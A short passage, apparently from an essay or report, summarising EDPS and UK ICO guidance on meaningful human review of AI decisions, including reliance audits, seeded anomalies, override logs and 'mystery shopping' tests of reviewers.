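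The EDPS takes a similar view of checks in general. Its report says that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions, and that an organisation should treat a system as if it were acting alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. The report recommends regular external audits of how far people depend on the system, and suggests using simulated anomalies to test whether reviewers are paying attention. It also says that two people can check a decision, either one after the other or in parallel without seeing each other's answers. The report is guidance and expressly offers no legal interpretation.

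*Human review*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what the regulator expects from organisations that use AI with personal data. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge the system. Organisations should document how they test it, including the sample size and the acceptable error rate, and log each override with the reasons for it. The ICO also expects a log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered in making them, which matters because a log of overrides alone would not record careless approvals.

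These expectations go well beyond having a person present, but most of the testing concerns the AI system and the process, not how many errors each reviewer catches. The ICO does suggest that organisations consider "mystery shopping", in which they deliberately give misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. This seems to test whether reviewers stand by a justified objection under pressure. Unlike a seeded error, it would not test reviewers who never object.
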